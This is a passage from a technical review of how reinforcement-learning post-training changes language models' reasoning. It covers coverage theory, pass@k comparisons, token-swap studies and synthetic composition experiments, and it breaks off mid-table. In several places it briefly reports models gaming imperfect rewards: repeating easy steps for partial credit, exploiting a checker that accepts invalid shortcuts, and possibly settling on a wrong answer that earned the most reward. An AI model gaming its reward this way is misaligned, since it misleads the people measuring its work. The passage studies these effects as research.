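Their guarantee for maximum likelihood also contains a term that, for simple classes of models, shrinks little as N grows. This term comes from responses that the training data contain too little information about, such as those to the unseen prompt types in the illustration above. Both theories therefore imply that sampling fails in the same places, although one emphasises how much pretraining covers and the other how hard the gaps are to overcome.

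### Rewards and computing time

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu count reward queries. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) also count the responses the learner has to generate. The two numbers can differ enormously.

Their policies are base models reweighted by exp(θ · φ(x, y)/β), where φ now describes a complete response with d features. In this setting, the difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their features, so an algorithm can learn something about better responses from the reward of a poor one. With a 0/1 reward, it learns little from a wrong answer except that it is wrong. Earlier work had shown that the number of rewards needed by XPO, the exploration algorithm that also appears in the theory of self-improvement, grows only with d² and the desired precision, however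 rarely the base model gives a good response.

Foster and colleagues prove that good coverage is still necessary for fast computation. Their coverage coefficient, C_cov, is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any response. With rewards scaled to a range of one, there are cases in which any algorithm that doesn't try a constant fraction of all possible responses must generate at least about

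min(e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C_cov)

responses. The proof hides one good response among many. The learner can search through possible values of θ until it finds one that makes the hidden response likely, which takes exponentially long in d, or it can sample from the base model until the response appears.

This bound depends heavily on β. Its middle term is about 150 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10^21 at β = 0.01. A strong penalty keeps the optimal policy close to the base model, which shortens the search for it.

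The SpannerSampling algorithm reduces the number of rewards needed while keeping computing time manageable. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model, but obtains rewards for a pair only if the two responses differ in a way that earlier rewards have not covered. The number of such pairs is bounded, no matter how many responses the algorithm draws. It then estimates the reward and reweights the base model by that estimate, ignoring the estimate where it is too uncertain. The number of responses it generates grows in proportion to C_cov. However, each answer from the finished system still takes about C_cov draws, so the method does not produce a model that succeeds on its first attempt.

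Changing only the training loss cannot achieve the same efficiency in general. Foster and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no algorithm that explores only with ordinary policies from this class can use both few reward evaluations and little computing time. This result applies to XPO and gives reason to doubt that an exploration bonus could efficiently replace coverage.

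### Rewards for partial answers

A combination lock with 20 dials of ten digits each has 10^20 possible combinations. Someone who learns only whether the whole combination is right may need to try all of them. If each dial clicks at the correct digit, 200 attempts are enough.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove the corresponding result for process rewards. Their process reward shows after every token whether the response so far matches the correct one. If the current model's full response is wrong, the learner goes through the positions in order, trying tokens from a mixture of the base model and random guesses until one matches. The worst-case number of tries needed to find a correct response falls from the order of k^N to the order of N·k, ignoring logarithmic factors. In their synthetic setting, with k = 32 and N = 128, it falls from about 10^193 to about 4,000.

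Process rewards also require less of the base model, which needs a reasonable chance of producing each correct token after a correct beginning rather than of producing the whole response. If that chance is 0.5 at each of 40 positions, the full response has a probability of about 10^−12, but a search with process rewards takes around 80 attempts, sampling only from the base model. In the synthetic experiment, process rewards raised the average probability of a correct response on the four clusters where outcome rewards had failed, and the test error kept falling after it had levelled off under outcome rewards.

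Such a reward carries far more information than one based only on the finished answer. With at most N·k queries, the learner can recover the entire correct response, which is the label a supervised learner would have received. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu assume an accurate process reward and leave open how to learn one efficiently. For real reasoning, where many beginnings can lead to a correct answer, judging a partial solution may be nearly as hard as finishing it.

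Scores for complete responses are sometimes enough. Foster and colleagues point out that a policy can make a response of H tokens up to 2^H times as likely as the base model does, or about 10^30 times for 100 tokens, while making each token at most twice as likely. They give an algorithm that receives rewards only for complete responses, but the computation it needs depends on the per-token factor. The algorithm must be able to restart generation from chosen points, and it assumes that the optimal policy has a simple linear form at every token. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

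### Teaching a model one quotation

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the role of starting probability by varying it. The task was to produce a film quotation about a box of chocolates. They fine-tuned one version of each model on data in which 20% of the examples contained the quotation, and another version to avoid it. They then ran reinforcement learning on both versions and on the unmodified model, rewarding only responses that contained the exact quotation and penalizing extra text. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

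| Model | Tuned toward the quotation | Unmodified | Tuned away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

The results closely match the group arithmetic. At a success rate of 3.52%, a group of eight contains the quotation about 25% of the time, and the unmodified Qwen2-7B learned it after a plateau of roughly 40 steps. At 0.48%, only about 4% of groups would contain it. Clay and colleagues write that the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B failed entirely, but its success rate rose twentyfold, to 10%. That increase looks more like slow learning than a fixed limit, and a longer run might have raised the rate further.

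They then replaced the reward with one based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the response into the quotation. This reward still scores only finished responses, but it gives partial credit, so two failures can receive different scores and provide a training signal. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. But the version of Qwen3-1.7B already tuned toward the quotation produced an exact match less often than under the strict reward, probably because near misses now earned almost as much reward as exact matches.

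A second experiment used one AIME problem, which is to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The expression factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), which gives 51 pairs from one factor and 67 from the other. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 117. For the denser reward, a 32-billion-parameter model judged whether each response had reached five milestones in the solution. Together, the milestones were worth up to 0.6, and a correct final answer earned 1. Clay and colleagues also deducted points for repeating steps without making progress, because models tend to repeat easy steps to collect partial credit.

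| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, % correct in 128 samples | Tuned toward the answer | Unmodified | Tuned away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.6 | 3.92 | 0.00 |
| After training with the strict reward | 85.9 | 10.2 | 0.00 |
| After training with the denser reward | 86.7 | 92.2 | 0.00 |

In the experiments by Clay and colleagues, a denser reward helped training amplify answers that were uncommon but available in the base model. This is narrower than their conclusion that a dense and accurate reward can teach behaviour with vanishing support in the base model. The unmodified model had already solved the AIME problem in about five of 128 samples, and Qwen3-1.7B had produced the quotation about once in 200, so both behaviours were within the base model's effective support at a budget of a few hundred samples. No model that started at 0.00% gave the target answer with either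 reward. Training and testing also used the same quotation or the same problem, and the milestones came from the problem's known solution.

The models tuned away from their targets are hard to interpret as examples of missing knowledge, because the tuning may have blocked a few tokens and left the rest of the skill intact. On the AIME problem, the suppressed model's average reward rose to about 0.6 while its accuracy stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues interpret this as the model relearning the intermediate steps. But their reward function gave exactly 0.6 to the answer 118, which results from counting (0, 0) twice, so the model may instead have learned to give the wrong answer with the highest reward.

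## Comparing base and trained models over many attempts

If training can amplify only the answers it samples, a trained model should solve few problems that its base model fails to solve in many attempts. Researchers can test this directly by giving both models the same problems and the same large number of attempts. In most comparisons, the trained model solves more problems on the first attempt, but the base model catches up or overtakes it as the number of attempts grows. Some of that pattern comes from how performance is measured, and recent work shows that much of the first-attempt gain has little to do with which problems a model can solve.

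### Where the curves cross

Yue and colleagues tested models that other groups had released, most of them trained with GRPO. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with their trained versions. They also included two models with strong competition scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B (DAPO is a variant of GRPO). Other tests covered programming and problems that combine text and images. Models typically got 128 attempts per problem on the larger mathematics benchmarks and 1,024 on the small competition sets, with up to 16,384 tokens per attempt.

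The trained models led on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a trained model's initial lead of nearly 30 points disappeared as attempts increased. With enough attempts, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. In a range of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model did not.

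Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt and within 256 attempts.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, 1 / 256 | Held-out problems, 1 / 256 | MATH500, 1 / 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
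| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the first-attempt gain on held-out problems and lowered the score at 256 attempts by less than a point. The next 300 steps added about 3 points on the first attempt but lowered the score at 256 attempts by more than 4. At 128 prompts per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the training problems, so overtraining on a small set may explain much of the later decline. Three of the six algorithms compared in the paper scored between 69.2% and 69.7% on the held-out problems at 256 attempts, slightly above the base model. The base model therefore does not always score higher with many attempts, although the paper's summary suggests that it does.

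Sampling 32 responses per prompt during training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. Adding a small KL penalty left first-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse. He et al. had found that a much stronger penalty preserved variety in Lean proofs, so the penalty's effect seems to depend on its size and the setting.

### Lucky guesses

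To see how many successes were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand for problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one soundly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model had a sound solution for five of the six rarely solved problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The pass@k curves on the 18 problems looked much like those on the full set.

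This check is harder than it sounds. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct reaches the right answer through two errors that cancel. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of the listed items. The solution should subtract 905 (437 + 2 × 234) from 2,024 (195 + 367 + 562 + 900), but the model writes 805 and 1,924. Both are 100 too low, so the difference is still 1,119, and the model gets the correct answer, 73.

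*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning) are correct. Another language model judges the reasoning. By this measure, DAPO-32B stayed ahead of its base model on AIME problems at every k tested. The judge can make mistakes, and it may favour a trained model's tidier solutions. But the result shows that whether a base model overtakes its trained version on the AIME can depend on what counts as a success.

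Lucky guesses can't explain every crossing, because Yue and colleagues also found crossings in programming, and He and colleagues found them in Lean proofs. In those domains, at least some trained models lost solutions that their base models could find.

### Problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues sort each problem by whether the base model, the trained model, both or neither solved it at least once. A benchmark average would hide how many problems only one of the models solved. They gave most models 4,096 or 8,192 attempts per problem on mathematics and at least 1,024 on other tasks, including programming, logic puzzles and factual questions. They tested OLMo-2-1B only on mathematics, with 256 attempts per problem.

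| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Losses exceeded gains for every model tested, but chance accounts for some of both. A model that solves a problem with probability 0.001 per attempt has about a 77% chance (0.999^256) of failing all 256 attempts. If a second model has the same success rate, there is an 18% chance that only the first solves the problem in 256 attempts, and the same chance that only the second does. About a third of such problems would therefore appear as gains or losses even if training had changed nothing.

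Chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. ProRL-1.5B-v2's 48 gains and 175 losses are much too uneven to be explained by chance, but the counts for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and OLMo-2-1B could be. A gain also does not show that the base model cannot solve the problem. After 256 failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is still about 1.2%.

Longer training increased the number of problems lost, as it did in the runs of Yue and colleagues. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of DAPO. On olympiad problems, the number lost rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number gained fell from 13 to 5. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, coverage at 256 attempts started at 70%, rose to 73% at some intermediate checkpoints (a gain of one problem), and ended at 67%.

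### ProRL and the choice of problems

The main evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen the base model's distribution comes from Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*. They argue that most studies train too briefly, and on mathematics, where base models are already well prepared. They trained a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They used a KL penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, which they periodically reset. They report that the trained model solved some tasks that the base model failed however many attempts it was given.

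Wu and colleagues tested these claims with more attempts per problem. On nine kinds of puzzle, including the graph colouring mentioned earlier, both models eventually solved every problem. On three others, including a harder version of graph colouring with 20 vertices, ProRL kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. On three more, the base model overtook it. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, for example, ProRL scored 28% and the base model 4% with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the base model 40%.

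Of the 48 problems that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, which gives some support to Liu and colleagues' point about domains. But the model also lost 113 non-mathematics problems. Its lead over the base model persisted on three tasks, which contradicts the claim that the base model catches up within a practical number of attempts. This result is still consistent with reward reweighting, because reweighting with repeated reference resets can make an answer reliable even if the base model gives it only once in a million attempts.

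The choice of problems also affects the count. Wu and colleagues paid special attention to puzzles that the ProRL paper had named as hard for the base model. Choosing problems that a model happened to fail makes that model look worse than it is. If a model has a 0.001 chance of solving a problem on each attempt and fails all 256 attempts, it still has about a 23% chance of solving the problem in another 256. Choosing problems that the base model sometimes solves creates the opposite bias, because it excludes most of the problems that training could newly make solvable. Benchmarks that the base model almost completes, such as MATH500 at 96%, can show many losses but few gains.

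### Variety of tokens and variety of answers

Trained models usually produce less varied responses at a given temperature, which puts them at a disadvantage when they have many attempts. Yue and colleagues tested whether this explains the crossing. They raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy, or average uncertainty about the next token, matched the base model's. On one competition set, this meant raising the temperature from 0.6 to 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

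Measurements by Wu and colleagues suggest that this control is incomplete. They used entropy to compare uncertainty about the next token with variation in the final answers of 32 responses.

| Model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL and its base model | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B and its base model | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

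Both trained models were less certain about each token than their base models, yet their answers agreed more often. A model can vary its wording and still follow the same line of reasoning to the same result. Giving two models the same token entropy therefore doesn't give them the same variety of answers, which matters more for pass@k. Some of the fall in answer entropy comes from the trained models being correct more often, since correct responses to a mathematics problem all end in the same answer.

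### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues contrast these results with distillation, in which a model learns from reasoning that a stronger model has written. The pass@k curve of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, stayed well above its base model's. The comparison shows that further training can raise the whole curve, but it is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself because the source of the answers changed along with the training method, as in the comparisons Li and Liu criticise.

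Wu and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset, DeepMath-103K, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO model led on the first attempt, with 40.8% against 36.0%. At 256 attempts, the supervised model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the DAPO model 55.2%. Across six benchmarks, supervised training never reduced the number of problems solved, while DAPO reduced it on four. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the supervised model had written solutions to imitate, whereas the DAPO model learned only from its own attempts and a checker.

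### Running out of tokens

A model can also fail because it reaches its token limit before it answers. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this cause from the others in 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All of them started from "thinking" models, which write long reasoning before they answer, so "base model" in this comparison means a model that already reasons at length. For any token limit,

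accuracy = share of attempts that finish × share of finished attempts that are correct

Suppose a base model finishes 60% of its attempts and gets 70% of those right, for an accuracy of 42%. After training, it finishes 90% and gets 75% of those right, for an accuracy of 67.5%. Of the 25.5-point gain, Yang assigns 22.5 points (0.30 × 0.75) to finishing and 3 points (0.60 × 0.05) to reliability. Someone who looked only at accuracy would mistake this gain, which comes mostly from stopping sooner, for a large improvement in reasoning.

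He then separates out a third part, "reach", which is the trained model's score on problems where the base model finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong. Chance produces such cases in both directions, so he subtracts the base model's score on problems where the trained model did the same.

At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, changes in how often the models finished their answers accounted for 82% of the change in accuracy, whether accuracy rose or fell. The base models could solve many of the same problems with a higher limit. On problems where the trained models had finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models scored 80%.

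Yang's fairer comparison uses the token limit each model was trained with. For the four models whose base model still often ran out of tokens at that limit, finishing added an average of 7.8 points on physics problems, and reliability added 0.2. On only the problems that both the base and trained models finished, reliability added about 2 points. For the other sixteen models, finishing added 0.2 points and reliability added 3.2. Reach added an average of 0.3 points across all twenty models, and never more than 2.1 on any of the four physics and mathematics sets.

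Most problems that seemed solvable only after training turned out not to be real gains. In eight attempts, a model can fail many problems that it sometimes solves, so Yang examined 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved at 16,000 tokens. With 56 more attempts, the base models solved 87 of them. For 22 of the remaining 34, the difference disappeared when he sampled both models again, and for another nine, the answers differed only in form. That left three real gains. A further 23 cases at the models' own training limits added two more.

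He also investigated what caused the gains in reliability. For 40 problems that the base model solved in one to four of its eight attempts, he used a language model to look for the step that made the trained model's solution succeed. It found 26 such steps, all of which also appeared in the base model's other attempts. In 17 cases, one of the base model's wrong solutions contained the step but failed to carry it through. This is close to what the sharpening hypothesis predicts, but for single steps instead of whole answers.

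The figure for reach is small partly because of its definition. If the base model failed all eight attempts at a problem but ran out of tokens in at least one, Yang counts the trained model's success as finishing or reliability. Such problems accounted for between a tenth and a third of the gain, and the base models solved fewer than half of them when given 64,000 tokens. Counting them as reach would raise the figure for ProRL-1.5B-v2 to 6.7 points at its training limit, but no other model's figure would exceed 2.

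There are other reasons for caution. Yang's main physics set contains only problems that another thinking model could sometimes solve, which limits how much reach it can show, although an unfiltered set showed at most 1.8 points of reach. On that harder set, the two models with the most reach were QuestA and KnowRL, whose training prompts included partial solutions or hints. Of their 19 clearest gains, 13 held up when read individually. The answer checker was strict about the form of answers, which explained 12 of the 40 reliability wins. One language model did most of the reading, and one author checked a sample of its claims about new steps.

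### A small share of tokens

Yue and colleagues also concluded that the trained model's reasoning already exists in the base model's distribution. They based this partly on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. For two AIME problems, the trained model's responses had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical responses. But a response can have low perplexity even if a few of its tokens are unlikely. If the base model gives 990 tokens in a response a probability of 1 and the other ten a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is only 1.02, close to the minimum of 1. The base model would produce that response only about once in ten billion attempts.

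In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the token probabilities of Qwen2.5-32B with those of two versions trained with reinforcement learning. The probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO, the stronger version. Supervised fine-tuning changed them at far more positions.

They then mixed the two models, much as Zhang and colleagues did with a smaller model. The base model wrote the response, but wherever the two models' probabilities differed by more than a threshold, they drew the next token from the trained model. They also ran the reverse experiment, putting the base model's choices into the trained model's responses. The table shows how many tokens they had to replace on AIME 2024 to recover or remove the gain from training.

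| Experiment | Tokens changed per response | Share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with SimpleRL tokens | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% → above 25% |
| SimpleRL with base-model tokens | 29 | 5% | 25.5% → below 8.3% |
| Base model with DAPO tokens | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → above 44% |
| DAPO with base-model tokens | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → below 8.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so no single token was decisive. At positions where the models' predictions clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues conclude that training mostly moves probability among tokens that were already plausible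 under the base model. They add that the rare low-probability tokens may still matter, because they are more common in the stronger model.

In these experiments, the trained model determined both where to intervene and which token to use, and the base model had neither piece of information. When a problem requires a long series of such choices, each choice can be among the base model's most likely tokens without the base model producing the complete solution in any practical number of samples.

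## Experiments where the pretraining data are known

A solution that a base model almost never gives may still consist of steps it takes routinely. In a released language model, it is hard to tell whether reinforcement learning assembled such a solution or uncovered one that was already in the pretraining text, because few people know what that text contained. Several groups have therefore trained models on artificial data, so that they know which operations the models have practised and can check every step of a solution with a program. In these experiments, reinforcement learning builds solutions that the base model does not produce in a thousand attempts, but it seems to need a base model that already solves some easier problems of the same kind.

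### Rewriting words in a 20-symbol grammar

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran the most tightly controlled of these experiments in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*. They generated a grammar with 20 symbols, each with one to three possible expansions that are two to six symbols long. For example, q can expand into imr, and the reverse operation, contraction, turns imr back into q. No two symbols share an expansion, so each contraction has only one possible result. They pretrained a small transformer from scratch on chains of 5 to 50 random expansions and contractions, with only one operation per line. These single operations are the model's primitive skills.

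For reinforcement learning, they expanded one symbol repeatedly into a long word and asked the model to write out the contractions that lead back to that symbol. The reward was 1 if each line had the right format and began with the word that ended the previous line, and the last symbol was correct. Otherwise it was 0. The checker did not test whether a contraction followed the grammar, so a model could earn the reward using rules that were not in the grammar.

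Responses were limited to 256 tokens. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution in primitive steps exceeds this limit, so a model has to shorten its working even if it never makes a mistake. The table shows one of the paper's examples, in which the word bbimrgdg must become b. The primitive solution takes four steps, one more than the illustrative limit of three. The right-hand column shows a shorter solution that uses the two kinds of valid shortcut the paper defines.

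| Step | Primitive solution | Compressed solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bbimrgdg → bbqgdg (imr becomes q) | bbimrgdg → bbqjg (imr becomes q and gd becomes j) |
| 2 | bbqgdg → bbqjg (gd becomes j) | bbqjg → b (bb becomes s, then sqjg becomes b) |
| 3 | bbqjg → sqjg (bb becomes s) | |
| 4 | sqjg → b (sqjg becomes b) | |

The first compressed step is a "parallel contraction", which performs two independent contractions at once. The next is a "macro contraction", which merges two contractions where one needs the result of the other. Any other shortcut is "spurious". For instance, a model could write bbimrgdg → ic → b. The last step is valid because b can expand into ic, but no series of contractions turns bbimrgdg into ic. The checker would still give this solution the full reward, but an audit against the grammar reveals the invalid step.

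### Problems the base model never solved

Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the pretrained model on 80 held-out problems that were too long for primitive solutions, divided into five groups of 16. With 1,024 attempts per problem, it solved ten, three and one of the problems in the three easiest groups and none in the two hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in the hardest groups within 16 attempts.

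The base model failed all 32,768 attempts on the two hardest groups, so its average success rate there is below about one in 11,000, with 95% confidence. A proponent of sharpening could still argue that a million attempts might include a success. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, which under the exact reweighting formula would allow the odds of success to grow by a factor of e^1000, so the size of the gain alone cannot rule out reweighting. But the training problems were at most two steps over the limit, so the model never received a reward on a problem as hard as those in the two hardest groups.

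The comparison method was rejection fine-tuning (RFT), which trains a model to imitate only its own successful attempts. RFT used the same prompts, number of attempts per prompt and optimiser as GRPO. It improved faster at first but then levelled off, while GRPO kept improving and gained its largest lead on the hardest problems. Early in GRPO training, successful solutions consisted mostly of primitive contractions. Macro contractions began to spread after about 5,000 iterations and had become more common than primitive ones by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions spread later.

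RFT also produced many shortcuts, but most of them were spurious. Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference with a short calculation. Suppose n of the G responses to a prompt succeed. Let k⁺ be the number of successful responses that contain a certain pattern, and k⁻ the number of failed ones. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's push on the pattern has the same sign as

k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

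If two of four responses succeed, and a spurious rewrite appears in one success and both failures, the rewrite's frequency among successes minus its frequency among failures is 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, so GRPO makes the rewrite less likely. RFT trains the model only on the two successes, so the model learns to copy the rewrite from one of them. With unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods would move the model in the same direction, which may be why RFT does well early on.

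The audit can count a guess as a valid macro contraction. Every word is generated by expanding its target symbol, so a single line that jumps from the whole word to the target always meets the paper's definition. According to the main text, the model is given only the word, but according to an appendix it is also given the target, which would make the jump easy. Most macro contractions late in training reused patterns from earlier checkpoints, which suggests that the model had learned general shortcuts, though repeated testing on the same problems could also produce some reuse.

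### What pretraining had to supply

Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the pretraining data, using a weight, ρ, that made contractions more likely whenever the current word allowed one. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction, all otherwise equally likely, the next step is a contraction 25% of the time with ρ = 1 and 57% of the time with ρ = 4. A higher weight therefore puts more contractions, and more long runs of them, in the pretraining data.

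With a low weight, reinforcement learning never reliably produced valid shortcuts. To test whether the number of contractions or their order was responsible, the experimenters built a dataset with about as many contractions as the ρ = 2 data but fewer in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the ρ = 1 model. The model therefore had to learn to follow one contraction with another, as well as each contraction itself, before reinforcement learning could extend and compress these sequences.

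Abdulsalam and colleagues tested whether the result holds outside the grammar by training Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pretrained language model, to simplify Boolean circuits. These circuits combine true-or-false variables through logic gates. The researchers used meaningless tokens for the gates and taught the model by supervised training what each gate did and how to remove one gate at a time. They then ran GRPO with a reward for the final answer and a limit of 128 tokens, which forced the model to merge steps on the harder circuits. Supervised training had not demonstrated any of the shortcuts listed in the table, which shows how often the trained model correctly used each one on held-out circuits where it applied.

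| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

The variable names changed with every circuit, so the model could not have memorised these shortcuts as strings. It also applied a shortcut that it had never needed in training. That shortcut works like the two it had practised, because in all three an inner expression always has the same value and drops out. The model never used the last shortcut, which relies on a different principle. Qwen3-4B had surely seen Boolean algebra in pretraining, so this experiment is less controlled than the one with the grammar.

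### Teaching f and g but withholding f(g(x))

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test of the same idea in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They wrote 25 functions that transform strings and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses a string, so applying the first and then the second turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit". They used supervised training to teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct all 25 functions one at a time. They then ran reinforcement learning on one set of functions, without showing the model their definitions, and tested it on combinations of the others.

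Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on problems with three or more functions stayed near zero. When training included combinations of two functions, accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three and from 1% to about 15% on combinations of four. RFT on the two-function problems never exceeded 2.6% on combinations of three. On combinations of two, it reached 15%, while reinforcement learning reached 64%.

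On hard problems, the trained model's advantage also grew with more attempts. On combinations of five functions, its lead over the model before reinforcement learning widened from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024. On one- and two-function problems the lead shrank, as it did in the experiments of Yue and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the earlier crossings may come from training and testing on problems that base models can already solve with enough attempts.

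The skill carried over to Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned basic Countdown skills solved 17% of three-number problems. After reinforcement learning on string functions alone, it solved 35%. A model with the string training but no Countdown skills failed completely.

Llama's pretraining data are not public, and they probably included a lot of code with nested function calls. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore object that the gains may come from amplifying the model's existing tendency to compose functions. The model could also solve many of the two-function problems in repeated attempts before reinforcement learning, so there were correct solutions to reward.

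Other experiments also suggest that practice on combinations matters. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate mathematical skills and found that they rarely solved problems that required combining those skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained problems together so that the answer to one became an input to the next. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on chains of two problems reached 73.7% accuracy on chains of three, compared with 46.4% after reinforcement learning on the original problems.

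Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Reinforcement learning helped with larger problems and with tree shapes absent from training, but models learned shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones. Models remained unreliable on some lopsided shapes even when compared with other shapes of the same depth, so the number of operations alone does not determine how hard a combination is to learn.

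*Select and Improve* (2026) found a case where reinforcement learning did not teach composition. Its model could solve individual algebra problems, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five of them did not improve performance unless supervised training had included some chains of two. The paper notes the tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues started with combinations short enough for the model to solve by chance, whereas chains of three to five may have been too long to yield any reward.

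### Knowing every part is not enough

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes a model's readiness for reinforcement learning on a problem with two measurements. "Full-solution support" is pass@k at the largest number of attempts the experimenter can afford. "Atomic primitive coverage" is the model's success rate on the solution's hardest single step, when a prompt supplies the intermediate result and names the operation to perform. Together they define three regimes:

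- **Amplification:** both are high, and reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more reliable.
- **Composition-limited:** the model can perform every step but rarely completes a solution.
- **Acquisition-limited:** both are low, so the model probably needs to learn some of the steps by other means.

If a model solves problems but fails tests of their supposed parts, Qu suspects that the tests are faulty or that the model is using a method the experimenter did not expect.

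Qu tested the framework with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 27415 into 74152 and then 04152. Each problem needed two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then applied the same GRPO procedure to each. The table gives single-attempt accuracy, in percent, before and after GRPO.

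| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
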